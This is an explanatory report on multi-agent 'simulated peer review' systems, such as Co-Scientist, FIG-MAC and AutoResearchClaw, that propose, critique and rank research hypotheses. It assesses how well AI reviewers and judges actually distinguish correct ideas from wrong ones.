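# Simulated peer review among language-model agents: how it refines research hypotheses and how reliable it is

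## What simulated peer review is and where it came from

In simulated peer review, some language-model agents propose research hypotheses, others criticise, score or rank them, and the hypotheses are revised before a person reads them. The name comes from peer review at journals and conferences, which send a manuscript to other specialists before publishing it. Since 2024, research groups have built such systems for machine learning, biomedicine and other fields. One example is Google's Co-Scientist, which generates, debates and ranks biomedical hypotheses.

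A research hypothesis is a proposed answer to an open question, precise enough that some observation could count against it. It often describes a mechanism. For example, in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had their system write each hypothesis as a causal chain from an initiating molecular event, through intermediate biological steps, to the laboratory finding to be explained.

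A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating this prediction. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools such as a literature search. An ordinary program calls it repeatedly. The agents in one system are often the same model under different instructions. D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *MARG* that their "expert" agents have no more information or expertise than the others, only a prompt that focuses them on one part of the job.

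All of this uses test-time compute, the computation a model does while answering rather than during training. So does writing a second draft, or writing ten first drafts and keeping one. Simulated peer review is therefore one of several ways to use that compute, and it has to be judged against the others.

In human peer review, reviewers look for errors, judge whether the work is new and important enough to publish, and write comments that prompt the authors to revise. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual stages as submission, review, rebuttal (the authors' reply), discussion, meta-review (a summary of the reviewers' opinions) and decision. Human review is imprecise. When NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave the same submissions to different sets of reviewers, the ratings differed significantly.

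### The smallest version

Stripped of everything optional, the pattern has five steps:

1. Propose: an agent receives a question and some background, and writes a hypothesis.
2. Criticise: a reviewing agent receives the hypothesis and a list of criteria, and returns its faults.
3. Revise: the proposing agent receives the hypothesis and the criticism, and writes a new version.
4. Select: a judge, usually another call to a language model, compares the versions and keeps the better one.
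5. Stop if the budget is spent or the criticism contains nothing left to fix. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 make up one critique round. The example below shows one round followed by a selection, using an invented finding that a soil bacterium survives an antibiotic better under blue light than in the dark.

| Agent | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing agent | The finding and a request to explain it | "Blue light triggers a stress response that protects the cells." |
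| Reviewing agent | The finding, the hypothesis, and three criteria: correctness, novelty, testability | The lamp also warms the dish, and warmth alone might explain the finding. "Stress response" covers dozens of mechanisms, so no single experiment could refute the claim. A literature search turned up no earlier report. |
| Proposing agent, second call | The finding, the first version and the criticism | "At constant temperature, blue light makes the cells produce more of a pump that expels the antibiotic. A strain without the pump's gene should survive no better in light than in the dark." |
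| AI judge | Both versions, unlabelled and in random order | The second version, because an experiment could refute it |

The second version is plainly more useful to a laboratory because the round of review made the hypothesis easier to test, but it is not more likely to be true. If extra pumps count as a stress response, the second version includes everything in the first and more, so it cannot be more probable.

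The agents also never raised the possibility that blue light simply breaks down the antibiotic, in which case the bacteria have done nothing. The proposed experiment would reveal this, because if so, the strain without the pump would still do better in the light.

### From self-correction to artificial reviewers

Machines were proposing hypotheses long before language models. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes Adam, a robot he helped build in the 2000s. Adam represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in formal logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and used the physical results to revise the hypotheses' probabilities. Simulated peer review screens hypotheses before the experiment, using only text, which is cheaper than testing them physically.

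The loop itself comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. They used one model with three prompts: one to write a draft, one to give feedback on it and one to revise. If *x* is the task, *y₀* the first draft and *f₀* the feedback on it, the model *M* produces each later draft from the whole history:

*yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)*

The method involves no further training. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as using test-time compute to let the model "think twice (or more)" about its answer.

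Madaan and colleagues ran the loop for up to four iterations on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. None of the tasks was hypothesis generation, and the gain varied by task. With GPT-4, the share of programs the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, while the share of mathematics problems it solved rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Poor feedback limited the gain in mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain grew to five points or more.

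So a model could often fix an error once it was pointed out, but was much worse at finding it. Feedback quality also mattered in other tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote texts to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Refining a hypothesis is more like the mathematics case, because fluent reasoning can hide an error and no one can supply the right answer.

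The next step was to have separate agents do the criticizing. From 2024, researchers did this for three purposes, which the literature does not always distinguish.

One purpose is to review finished papers. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025) survey this work in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* and see it, for now, as an aid to human reviewers. MARG, from January 2024, is an early multi-agent example. It ran on a version of GPT-4 that could not process a whole paper at once, so D'Arcy and colleagues gave each worker agent part of the text, put a leader agent in charge, and added expert agents for experiments, clarity and impact. Another group of agents then checked each comment and rewrote or deleted it. In a user study, MARG produced 3.7 good comments per paper, compared with 1.7 for the best simpler method.

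Having several agents was not enough to produce that gain. D'Arcy and colleagues also measured what share of human reviewers' comments each method reproduced, using GPT-4 to identify matches. With nearly the same task prompt, a single agent reproduced 10.6% and a group of agents 8.5%. Only the group with specialised roles did clearly better, at 15.8%.

A second purpose is to study peer review itself. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (June 2024) built *AgentReview*, a simulated conference with agents as reviewers, authors and area chairs (the officials who decide on papers). It runs in five phases: independent reviews, author replies, discussion among the reviewers, a meta-review and a decision. The agents reviewed 523 real submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Because the experimenters write the reviewers' characters, they can change one thing at a time. Making all three reviewers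 of a paper malicious, for instance, lowered the average final rating from 5.11 to 3.35 out of 10.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used simulation in *CABAL* because nobody can rerun a real conference with the same papers and reviewers and change only how the reviewers behave. Their agents, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, simulated reviewers who collude to get one another's papers to review, and collusion more than doubled their success. Results like these apply to human reviewers only to the extent that the agents resemble them, and they do not test whether criticism improves an idea.

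The remaining purpose, and the subject of this report, is to improve a hypothesis before anyone runs an experiment. The closest forerunner is *ResearchAgent* (Baek, Jauhar and colleagues, April 2024), which used a GPT-4 release from November 2023. The system starts from one influential paper, adds related papers and concepts from elsewhere in the literature, and writes a research problem, a method and an experimental design. Fifteen reviewing agents then comment, five on each part, each using its own criterion, and the system revises. Scores rose over the first rounds and levelled off after three.

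The evaluation's design partly explains the rise in that curve, because the GPT-4 judge scored ideas on the same criteria the reviewing agents had used to critique them. Baek and colleagues produced these criteria by collecting human researchers' scores for a small set of ideas and having a language model turn the scores into written descriptions. They also had ten expert researchers rate ideas generated from the experts' own papers, and the experts also preferred the full system to its stripped-down versions. But those versions differed in how much literature they drew on, so the preference does not isolate the effect of the reviewing agents.

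*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, August 2024) shows how easily the purposes of simulated review blur. In its system, a language model proposes machine-learning ideas, scores them for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, refines them over several rounds of self-reflection and discards those too close to published work. The system then runs the experiments and writes a paper, for less than $15. A separate reviewer based on GPT-4o assesses the finished manuscript, and this is the "simulated review process" mentioned in the abstract. Before the experiment, the system relies on self-criticism, much as in Self-Refine. The review can feed into later ideas, though, so over many cycles the distinction between assessing papers and refining ideas blurs.

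Studies of paper review are still relevant to hypothesis refinement because they allow reviewing agents' judgments to be compared with human ones. *LLM-REVal* (2025), for example, found that AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human-written ones on the same topic, a preference that human reviewers did not share. Inside a hypothesis system every candidate is AI-written, so this bias may largely cancel out, but it matters when an AI judge compares the system's ideas with a scientist's. Paper review is also an imperfect model for hypothesis review because a reviewer can check a finished paper's claims against its results, while a hypothesis has no results to check.

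### Why it is hard to tell whether it works

Self-Refine could be graded on mathematics because the answers were known, but nobody yet knows whether a hypothesis worth generating is true. As Byun and colleagues point out, the experiments needed to find out can be slow and expensive, so researchers have to judge a system before they learn whether its hypotheses are correct, if they ever do. A list of reference answers would not solve the problem, because a single starting paper may lead to many valid ideas, as Baek and colleagues note. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, treat machine-generated hypotheses as candidates until someone validates them, and find that benchmarks rarely track them through validation. Researchers therefore make do with three substitutes for checking correctness.

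The cheapest option is an AI judge, a language model that scores hypotheses or picks the better of two. It can judge thousands in an afternoon, but its agreement with experts varies between studies. In their ResearchAgent study, Baek and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.64 between GPT-4 and their human raters, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. In the largest test so far, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), scientists rated hypotheses that 26 language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own recent preprints, producing 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research then did the same task. No judge's correlation with the scientists exceeded 0.35 on any criterion, mostly because the judges rated nearly everything in the upper middle of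 the scale. The ResearchAgent figures may be higher partly because the ideas came from stronger and deliberately weakened versions of one system, which are easier to tell apart. Bao and colleagues' result deserves more weight because it draws on more than 5,000 scientists, compared with ten in the ResearchAgent study.

Expert ratings are the second substitute. Experts may know that a reagent does not work or that a rival group tried the idea years ago, but they are still guessing about the truth, and they have personal preferences. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and more highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue machine-generated hypotheses, whatever their rated quality. A high rating is useful for showing that an informed person finds an idea plausible or attractive, but the idea may still be wrong.

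The remaining kind of evidence is an experimental test, done in a laboratory or, for a hypothesis about software, by running the code. Only this kind of evidence bears directly on whether a hypothesis is true, though a negative result can mean that the experiment was faulty rather than that the hypothesis is false. Few hypotheses can be tested, because a system can write hundreds in the time it takes to grow one culture. Somebody has to choose which ones to test, and a success among those doesn't show how the rest would have done.

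## How the agents divide the work

The smallest version of simulated peer review has three jobs: proposing, criticising and judging. Larger systems split these jobs further and add agents that keep track of the whole collection of hypotheses. Google's Co-Scientist is unusually well documented because Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) published its prompts and an outline of its program, though not the source code, in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. The preprint appeared in February 2025 and the *Nature* version in May 2026, but the agents ran on Gemini 2.0, which Google has since replaced with stronger models.

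### From a research goal to a ranked list

A scientist starts Co-Scientist by typing a research goal, which can be a single sentence or come with hundreds of papers. The system turns the goal into a short research plan that states what the scientist wants, how to judge the results and what limits apply. One example concerns ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. The goal is a new explanation involving the nuclear pore, the gateway between a cell's nucleus and the rest of the cell. The plan requires a detailed mechanism and lists novelty and feasibility as criteria.

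The program copies these criteria into the prompts for writing, comparing and revising hypotheses. This keeps the agents on task, but all the agents may miss a weakness that the criteria don't cover.

The Supervisor agent then manages a queue of tasks. The other agents do not call one another. Each takes a task, reads what it needs from a shared memory and writes its result back, and the result triggers the next task. The published outline gives these rules:

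- A new hypothesis creates a review task.
- A finished review sends the hypothesis to a tournament, where the Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs.
- When the queue is empty, the Ranking agent runs more comparisons. If the hypotheses have stopped improving, the Evolution agent also works on the best ones.
- From time to time, the Meta-review agent summarises the criticism so far.
- The run ends when it reaches a set number of hypotheses or of comparisons per hypothesis.

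Several tasks can run at once, so one agent can review a hypothesis while another writes the next.

The text of the paper describes a more flexible Supervisor, which tracks whether new ideas or improved old ones are doing better and assigns work accordingly. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the announcement of the *Nature* paper, calls it an "adaptive planner". Without the source code, outsiders cannot tell how much planning it does.

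| Agent | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The research goal, then running statistics | A research plan and a queue of tasks |
| Generation | The plan, articles, earlier hypotheses and feedback | New hypotheses |
| Reflection | One hypothesis and related articles | A review of its novelty and correctness |
| Ranking | Two hypotheses and their reviews | A winner, and a new Elo rating for each (a number that rises with a win and falls with a loss) |
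| Proximity | Every pair of hypotheses | A map of which ones resemble each other |
| Evolution | The top-ranked hypotheses | New hypotheses that combine, simplify or depart from them |
| Meta-review | All reviews and records of the comparisons | Feedback for the other agents and, at the end, an overview for the scientist |

In the ALS example, the Generation agent proposed that cell stress chemically alters two proteins in the nuclear pore, which then trap another protein, TDP-43, and disrupt transport through the pore. The Reflection agent searched the literature and found that TDP-43 buildup and failed transport through the pore were already known in ALS, but the idea that altered pore proteins start the process was new. It also objected that the hypothesis did not explain why the disease mainly affects motor neurons.

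The Ranking agent received this hypothesis, a rival and a review of each, and wrote a debate among three imaginary experts. The experts chose the pore hypothesis because it was more focused and easier to test, although they found the rival bolder. Gottweis and colleagues warn that the example is an illustration and may contain scientific errors.

Scientists using the system can also add their own hypotheses to the tournament, write reviews or change the goal during a run. In a study of leukaemia drugs, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours choosing which of the final candidates to test.

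### Where the hypotheses come from

The Generation agent has four main strategies:

- Literature search. The agent searches the web, reads articles, summarises what they establish and builds a hypothesis on the summary.
- Simulated debate. The model writes a discussion among experts, which opens with three hypotheses. Each later turn asks questions, points out weaknesses and ends with an improved version. A debate usually lasts three to five turns and never more than ten.
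- Chains of assumptions. The agent looks for testable intermediate claims that would lead to a discovery if they were true, breaks them into smaller claims and assembles the pieces into a hypothesis.
- Expansion. The agent reads the existing hypotheses and the Meta-review agent's overview, and looks for areas that none of them covers.

The debate strategy includes a small version of the review process in the first step, so a hypothesis may go through several rounds of criticism before the Reflection agent receives it.

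Gottweis and colleagues counted how often each strategy produced a correct answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The most productive strategy accounted for only 13.8% of the correct answers. In a second test, the system tried to rediscover hypotheses from recent biology papers, and other strategies, including chains of assumptions, did better. They conclude that a variety of strategies is crucial. Their count is weak evidence for this because it depends partly on how often the system used each strategy. An ablation would remove one strategy and measure whether the others made up for it.

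The Proximity agent is meant to preserve diversity, or how much the hypotheses in a set differ from each other. It scores how similar each pair of hypotheses is, given the research goal. The system uses these scores to group related ideas, remove duplicates and arrange comparisons between similar hypotheses.

Gottweis and colleagues tested the agent and found that hypotheses it identified as similar also had similar quality scores. Two versions of the same idea ought to get similar scores, so this shows only that the agent recognises similarity, not that Co-Scientist explores more widely with the agent than without it.

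### Feedback without retraining

Co-Scientist changes its agents' output through their prompts, without changing the language model's weights (the numbers set during training). The Meta-review agent reads the reviews and debate records and lists recurring criticisms. The program adds this list to the other agents' prompts for the next round.

For ALS, the list included the criticism that many hypotheses could not show whether the proposed mechanism caused the disease or resulted from it. Another criticism was that terms such as "oxidative stress" were too vague and that hypotheses should name specific molecules. An agent that receives this advice will probably write a different hypothesis next time, even though the model itself has not changed.

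Giving the reviewing agents a summary of earlier reviews mainly makes their reviews more consistent. Gottweis and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a drug that cannot pass from the blood into the brain. If the agents notice the problem in 90% of reviews, the summary prompts them to check for it in all later ones. In their tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents that used this feedback were somewhat better at telling correct hypotheses from incorrect ones.

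The summary mostly passes on points that some reviews already contained, so it can pass on a mistaken criticism just as easily. It may also make the hypotheses more alike. The ALS list included a complaint that many ideas were only incrementally new, yet its advice to future authors was to favour testability when in doubt. The Generation agent uses the feedback selectively to limit this effect.

### Three other divisions of labour

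VirSci (Virtual Scientists, October 2024) imitates a research team. Its agents discuss a topic as colleagues and produce a short description of an idea. *Beyond Brainstorming* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2025) classifies VirSci's agents as homogeneous and their communication as "simple broadcast". Co-Scientist's agents have much more distinct jobs, and each receives only the material for its current task.

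*FIG-MAC* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works more like a journal with a fixed procedure. It has seven roles: research assistants gather literature, innovators draft a hypothesis, three kinds of reviewer assess it, coordinators combine the different views, and quality controllers revise the text. The reviewers work at the same time, one on technical validity, one on practicality and one on ethics. Each scores the hypothesis for novelty, significance, effectiveness, clarity and feasibility.

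The system combines the three reviews with a softmax, a formula that turns any set of numbers into weights that add up to 1. In its standard form, a reviewer with confidence *cᵢ* gets the weight

*wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)*

where *τ* controls how much confidence matters. Suppose the three confidences are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. With *τ* = 1, the most confident reviewer has 40% of the weight, and with *τ* = 0.1 it has 91%. Such weighting helps only if the more confident reviewer is also more likely to be right.

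In FIG-MAC, a hypothesis goes on to final polishing if its combined score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it goes back for revision until it passes or the budget runs out. This is simpler than a tournament because it needs no rival hypotheses, but it requires consistent scoring. That is difficult for AI judges, which rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale in Bao and colleagues' survey. If FIG-MAC's reviewers do the same, a small change in the threshold could pass almost every hypothesis or almost none.

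Chen, Gao and colleagues compared FIG-MAC with VirSci, using Alibaba's Qwen-Max model both to write the hypotheses and to score them. FIG-MAC scored 8.7 out of 10 for novelty and VirSci 8.5. These scores are labelled "expert ratings" in the results table, but the text makes clear that they came from the model. Five computer-science PhD students also scored hypotheses without knowing which system had produced them. Their average score was lower than the model's, 7.32 against 7.78, but they ranked the systems in the same order.

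*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, May 2026) also runs experiments, with one panel of agents before them and another after. In the first panel, an Innovator proposes risky hypotheses, a Pragmatist checks them against the available time and hardware, and a Contrarian looks for weaknesses. Another agent condenses their work into two to four hypotheses that an experiment could refute. After the experiment, an Optimist, a Skeptic and a Methodologist examine the results. The system then accepts the result, adjusts the experiment, or records the failure and returns to the hypothesis stage.

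Like Co-Scientist, AutoResearchClaw learns by adding text to prompts, but its lessons carry over from one project to the next. A lesson of severity *s* has weight *s* × 2^(−*t*/30) after *t* days, so its weight halves every 30 days.

On 25 machine-learning topics, AutoResearchClaw scored 54.7% higher than AI Scientist v2, the successor to the system by Lu and colleagues. An AI judge used a scoring guide to score the whole experimental stage, including the ability to repair broken code, so the gain does not measure the panels' contribution.

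### Who should be on the team

Chen, Tong and colleagues compared different types of agent team. The agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, discussed a machine-learning topic for four rounds with access to a literature search, and in a fifth round one of them wrote a research proposal. Teams had three members by default, and each type produced 1,000 proposals, 50 on each of 20 topics. The baseline was a single agent that reflected on its own ideas for the same number of rounds. Two AI judges, Qwen3-32B and o1-mini, scored the proposals from 1 to 10 on eight criteria and overall.

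| Team | Overall score, Qwen3-32B | Overall score, o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.75 | 7.52 |
| Three agents, no leader | 8.21 | 7.96 |
| Three agents, one leading | 8.32 | 7.98 |
| AI researcher, biologist and medical researcher | 8.52 | 8.09 |
| Senior, mid-career and first-year researchers | 8.48 | 8.09 |
| Three first-year PhD students | 7.73 | 7.56 |

Chen, Tong and colleagues conclude that discussion beats working alone, that a leader helps, and that diverse teams do best if they include expertise. Their evidence for a leader is weak. The 0.57-point gain they report with Qwen3-32B compares a group that has a leader with a single agent. Compared with a leaderless group, the leader added 0.11 points according to one judge and 0.02 according to the other.

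Larger teams did no better. After eight rounds of discussion, teams of three, four and five agents received scores of 8.09, 8.10 and 8.09 from o1-mini. A three-agent team's score rose from 7.96 after five rounds to 8.09 after eight, but only to 8.11 after twelve.

The prompts may explain much of the difference between the teams, so the experiment partly measured how well DeepSeek-V3 follows instructions. The single agent was told that its knowledge was limited and that its proposal should reflect "narrower perspectives", while the group was told that its knowledge was "more comprehensive". The students were told not to write beyond their experience. The interdisciplinary team had to show that it had integrated its fields, and its largest gain over the single agent, 1.57 points as scored by Qwen3-32B, was on the judges' criterion for how deeply a proposal integrated different perspectives.

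Human reviewers also compared 40 pairs of proposals, one by a single agent and one by a group, and preferred the group's in 87.5% of cases. They weren't told which was which, but an attentive reader could have guessed from the wording, unless the researchers removed revealing phrases. The single agent's prompt suggested admitting that a debate among several agents could refine the proposal, while the group's prompt required references to other participants.

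### What a role can add

Like MARG's "expert" agents, the "senior expert" and the "first-year student" in this study differed only in their prompts. A role prompt can only change which parts of the model's knowledge appear in its answer.

That can still be useful, because a model's answer rarely includes all the relevant information it has learned. In the blue-light example, an agent in the role of a photochemist might have suggested that the light was breaking down the antibiotic, provided the model had learned that light destroys some antibiotics. Roles can also direct agents to different parts of a task, which may be why specialised roles helped in MARG. But a role can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned or correct one it has learned wrongly.

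Adding reviewing agents doesn't help catch flaws that they all miss because they share a gap in their knowledge. As a hypothetical example, suppose one agent misses 30% of serious flaws. If three such agents made their mistakes independently, all three would miss the same flaw only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But suppose instead that 20% of the flaws require knowledge the model lacks, so every copy misses them, and that each copy independently misses one in eight of the rest. A single agent still misses 30%, but three copies together miss 20.2%, and adding more copies can't bring that below 20%.

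Search tools can fill some of those gaps by bringing in text that the model did not learn or does not recall. Without search, Co-Scientist's Reflection agent rated ideas from published papers as novel, and with search it usually recognised that they were not. FIG-MAC allows a more direct comparison of the effects of roles and literature, because Chen, Gao and colleagues ran a single model and the full team, each with and without access to a database of 26,917 AI papers and a map of how their ideas connect. They repeated the test with three models, including the older Mixtral 8x7B (2023) and Llama 3.1 70B (2024).

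| Model | Single model, no literature | Team, no literature | Single model with literature | Team with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.175 | 0.232 | 0.378 | 0.585 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.188 | 0.248 | 0.398 | 0.622 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.215 | 0.289 | 0.452 | 0.684 |

A formula calculates the novelty scores from text similarity and citations, without a judge. With Qwen-Max, the team structure alone added 0.074 and the literature alone added 0.237. With the literature available, the team structure added another 0.232. The other two models show the same pattern, which suggests that roles help most when the agents have outside material to work on.

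The comparison has two weaknesses. A team makes more calls to the model than a single agent does, and Chen, Gao and colleagues report no test in which both use the same amount of computation. The formula gives higher scores to hypotheses that are close to recent papers and far from older ones, so it may give an advantage to any system that has just read recent papers, whatever the quality of its ideas.

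AutoResearchClaw's second panel has an advantage over its first because it can criticise experimental results, which provide information that no search can find. A human reviewer can also contribute unpublished knowledge, such as the outcome of a failed experiment.

Another possible remedy is to use different models for different agents. Models from different companies are trained differently and may not share every gap, but they probably share many because they learn from much of the same public text. Gottweis and colleagues say that Co-Scientist could run on a combination of models, but they used Gemini for every agent. The agent teams in *Beyond Brainstorming* and *FIG-MAC* also ran on one model at a time, so none of these comparisons shows how much mixing models would help.

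## What the reviewing agent checks and how often it is right

The Self-Refine experiments showed that revision helps little when the feedback is poor. A mistaken criticism can even make a sound hypothesis worse. Co-Scientist's Reflection agent reviews hypotheses in six ways, which catch different errors.

### Six kinds of review

The initial review is a quick screen. The agent judges a hypothesis for correctness, quality, novelty and safety using only what the model learned in training, without searching the web. It can reject an idea that contradicts textbook knowledge, but it can recognize that an idea has already been published only if the model learned about the publication.

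Hypotheses that pass go on to a full review, which adds a literature search. The agent lists the parts of the hypothesis that are already known and judges how novel the rest is, as it did in the ALS example. The search catches hypotheses that repeat earlier work or contradict published results. But Co-Scientist relies on open-access articles, so it can miss earlier work behind a paywall, and it rarely finds failed experiments because few scientists publish them. If the published findings are wrong, the review may repeat the mistake.

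In deep verification, the agent lists the hypothesis's assumptions, splits each into smaller ones and checks them one at a time, outside the argument that makes them sound convincing. This is useful for long mechanisms, which can fail even when every step looks plausible. If a hypothesis needs ten independent assumptions and each is 95% likely, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Checking many assumptions also produces more false alarms. An agent that wrongly rejects 5% of true assumptions would object to about 40% of the hypotheses whose ten assumptions are all true. When an assumption fails, the agent also decides whether the hypothesis depends on it or could be fixed by a revision.

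In the blue-light example, deep verification might have exposed the explanation the agents overlooked, because the hypothesis assumes that the light leaves the antibiotic intact. But the hypothesis never states that assumption, and the agent can check only the assumptions it lists.

In an observation review, the agent searches earlier experiments for results that the hypothesis would explain better than existing accounts do, and adds any it finds to the hypothesis. Often it finds nothing important, as in the ALS example. This review can show that a hypothesis explains more than the finding it was written for, but it is a poor way to catch errors. A false hypothesis can also fit old results, especially if the agent has many to choose from, and adding only the successes makes the hypothesis look stronger to the next agent that reads it.

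In a simulation review, the agent steps through the proposed mechanism or experiment in words and notes where it could fail, for example because a step is missing or the experiment has no usable control. The language model predicts each step from what it has learned. Gottweis and colleagues say the method assumes that such models have acquired an internal model of how scientific phenomena behave. If that internal model is wrong about the biology, the simulation will probably contain the same error.

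The remaining type of review uses the tournament results. The agent checks hypotheses for problems that recur in earlier reviews and comparisons, so it catches faults that some reviews missed, but not faults that all of them missed.

### How well the reviews separate right from wrong

Gottweis and colleagues ran ablations on the literature search and the tournament-informed review, but not on deep verification, observation or simulation.

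The search was tested on hypotheses from 200 papers on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before journal review. The papers appeared after the model's training data ended, but their ideas were already public, so an accurate reviewer should have called them unoriginal. Without search, the agent gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10, or "very likely novel". With search, the average fell to 2.38, or "trivially modified".

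That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but search made the task easy because the agent could find the paper an idea came from. It is harder to recognise an idea that overlaps with earlier work but is worded differently. The test also couldn't measure how often the agent mistakes a new idea for an old one, because it contained no new ideas.

Search also raised the average correctness score for these hypotheses from 7.4 to 8.46. Gottweis and colleagues count this as an improvement because they treat the hypotheses as correct, but an agent that had started giving higher scores regardless of correctness would have produced the same result.

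A better test includes wrong answers as well as right ones. For this test, Gottweis and colleagues used the AUC, which is the chance that a scorer rates a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect scoring.

| Feature added | Test set | Model | AUC without | AUC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | GPQA | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.643 | 0.651 |
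| Meta-review feedback | GPQA, 1,680 ideas | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.629 | 0.634 |
| Meta-review feedback | Rediscovering hypotheses from recent papers, 600 ideas | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.521 | 0.597 |

All of these figures are closer to guessing than to perfect scoring. Given a correct and an incorrect GPQA answer, the agent would rate the correct one higher about 64 times in 100 without search and 65 times with search. On the rediscovery set, Meta-review feedback raised this rate from about 52 to 60 times in 100.

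The result of 0.521 is indistinguishable from guessing, because the margin of error would be about 0.05 either way with 600 independent ideas, half of them correct. The rise to 0.597 is more substantial. The changes on GPQA are tiny, and Gottweis and colleagues give no margins of error for them.

Even a weak reviewer can be useful as a filter. Suppose 10% of a system's hypotheses are correct and it keeps the top-scoring tenth. If the scores of correct and incorrect hypotheses follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.521 would raise the share of correct hypotheses among those kept to about 11%, an AUC of 0.597 to 16%, and an AUC of 0.651 to 21%. Doubling the share would save a laboratory a lot of work, but about four in five of the hypotheses it kept would still be wrong.

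The Meta-review tests may understate the agent's ability, because the system had already ranked the tested ideas highly, and wrong ones in that group are probably harder to spot. The rediscovery set also counts the published hypothesis as the right answer, although a different one might be true.

But these questions all have known answers, so the AUCs don't measure how often the agent is right about untested hypotheses.

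### How often criticisms of finished papers are right

Reviews of finished papers give better evidence about individual criticisms, because an expert can check each one against the text. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI reviewers, which could search the web and read the papers' supplementary files and code. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer for each paper.

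| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their correct criticisms concerned something important. This may be partly because each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, while human reviewers made about nine on average and had no reason to leave out small points.

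The error rates are also approximate, because two scientists rating the same criticism disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.2 was wrong. Most of the AI reviewers' errors came from lacking knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material spread across long files, or treating a minor issue as serious.

The study also helps show whether models from different companies share blind spots. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers and used GPT-5.4 to decide whether both made the same point. They did in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and about 3% of pairs from two humans. Short lists inflate the AI figure, because two identical lists of four points match in 4 of 16 pairs, while two identical lists of nine match in 9 of 81.

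Coverage, the share of the human reviewers' criticisms that the AI reviewers also raised, is a better guide. One AI reviewer raised 27% of them, and the three together raised 46%. If the models had raised points independently of one another, three would have raised about 61%. Part of the shortfall arises because some flaws are easier for any reviewer to spot. Mixing models therefore helps, but less than adding independent reviewers would.

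### How many flaws AI reviewers find

A reviewer can be right about everything it mentions and still miss the most serious flaw. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of known flaws each reviewer found in 600 papers from three machine-learning conferences. A paper's known flaws were those raised in any of its human or AI reviews, except the ones that an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, considered invalid.

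Human reviews found 31% of the critical flaws on average. Reviewer2, which first selects the aspects of a paper to examine, found 64%, the most of the five specialised AI systems. DeepReview found 35%, and the other three found between 20% and 25%. At least 3.6% of the flaws that Reviewer2 raised were invalid, compared with at least 16.2% for CycleReviewer.

These shares are probably too high, because the pool leaves out any flaw that every reviewer missed. The method also favours systems that raise many points, since they supply much of the list their reviews are graded against. But Reviewer2 still came first when Phan and colleagues used judges from two other companies. On a sample of 60 papers, the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found 69% of critical flaws with a single prompt, so a stronger model may make up for a simpler procedure.

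Another way to measure detection is to plant errors. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) did this to test the system that had reviewed submissions to AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in autumn 2025. The system used a frontier model in five stages, each to find a different kind of problem. Some stages could run code or search the web. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

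For the test, a language model inserted 783 errors, one at a time, into papers from the previous year's conference. The baseline was a review written from a single prompt.

| Type of planted error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments and evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
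| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

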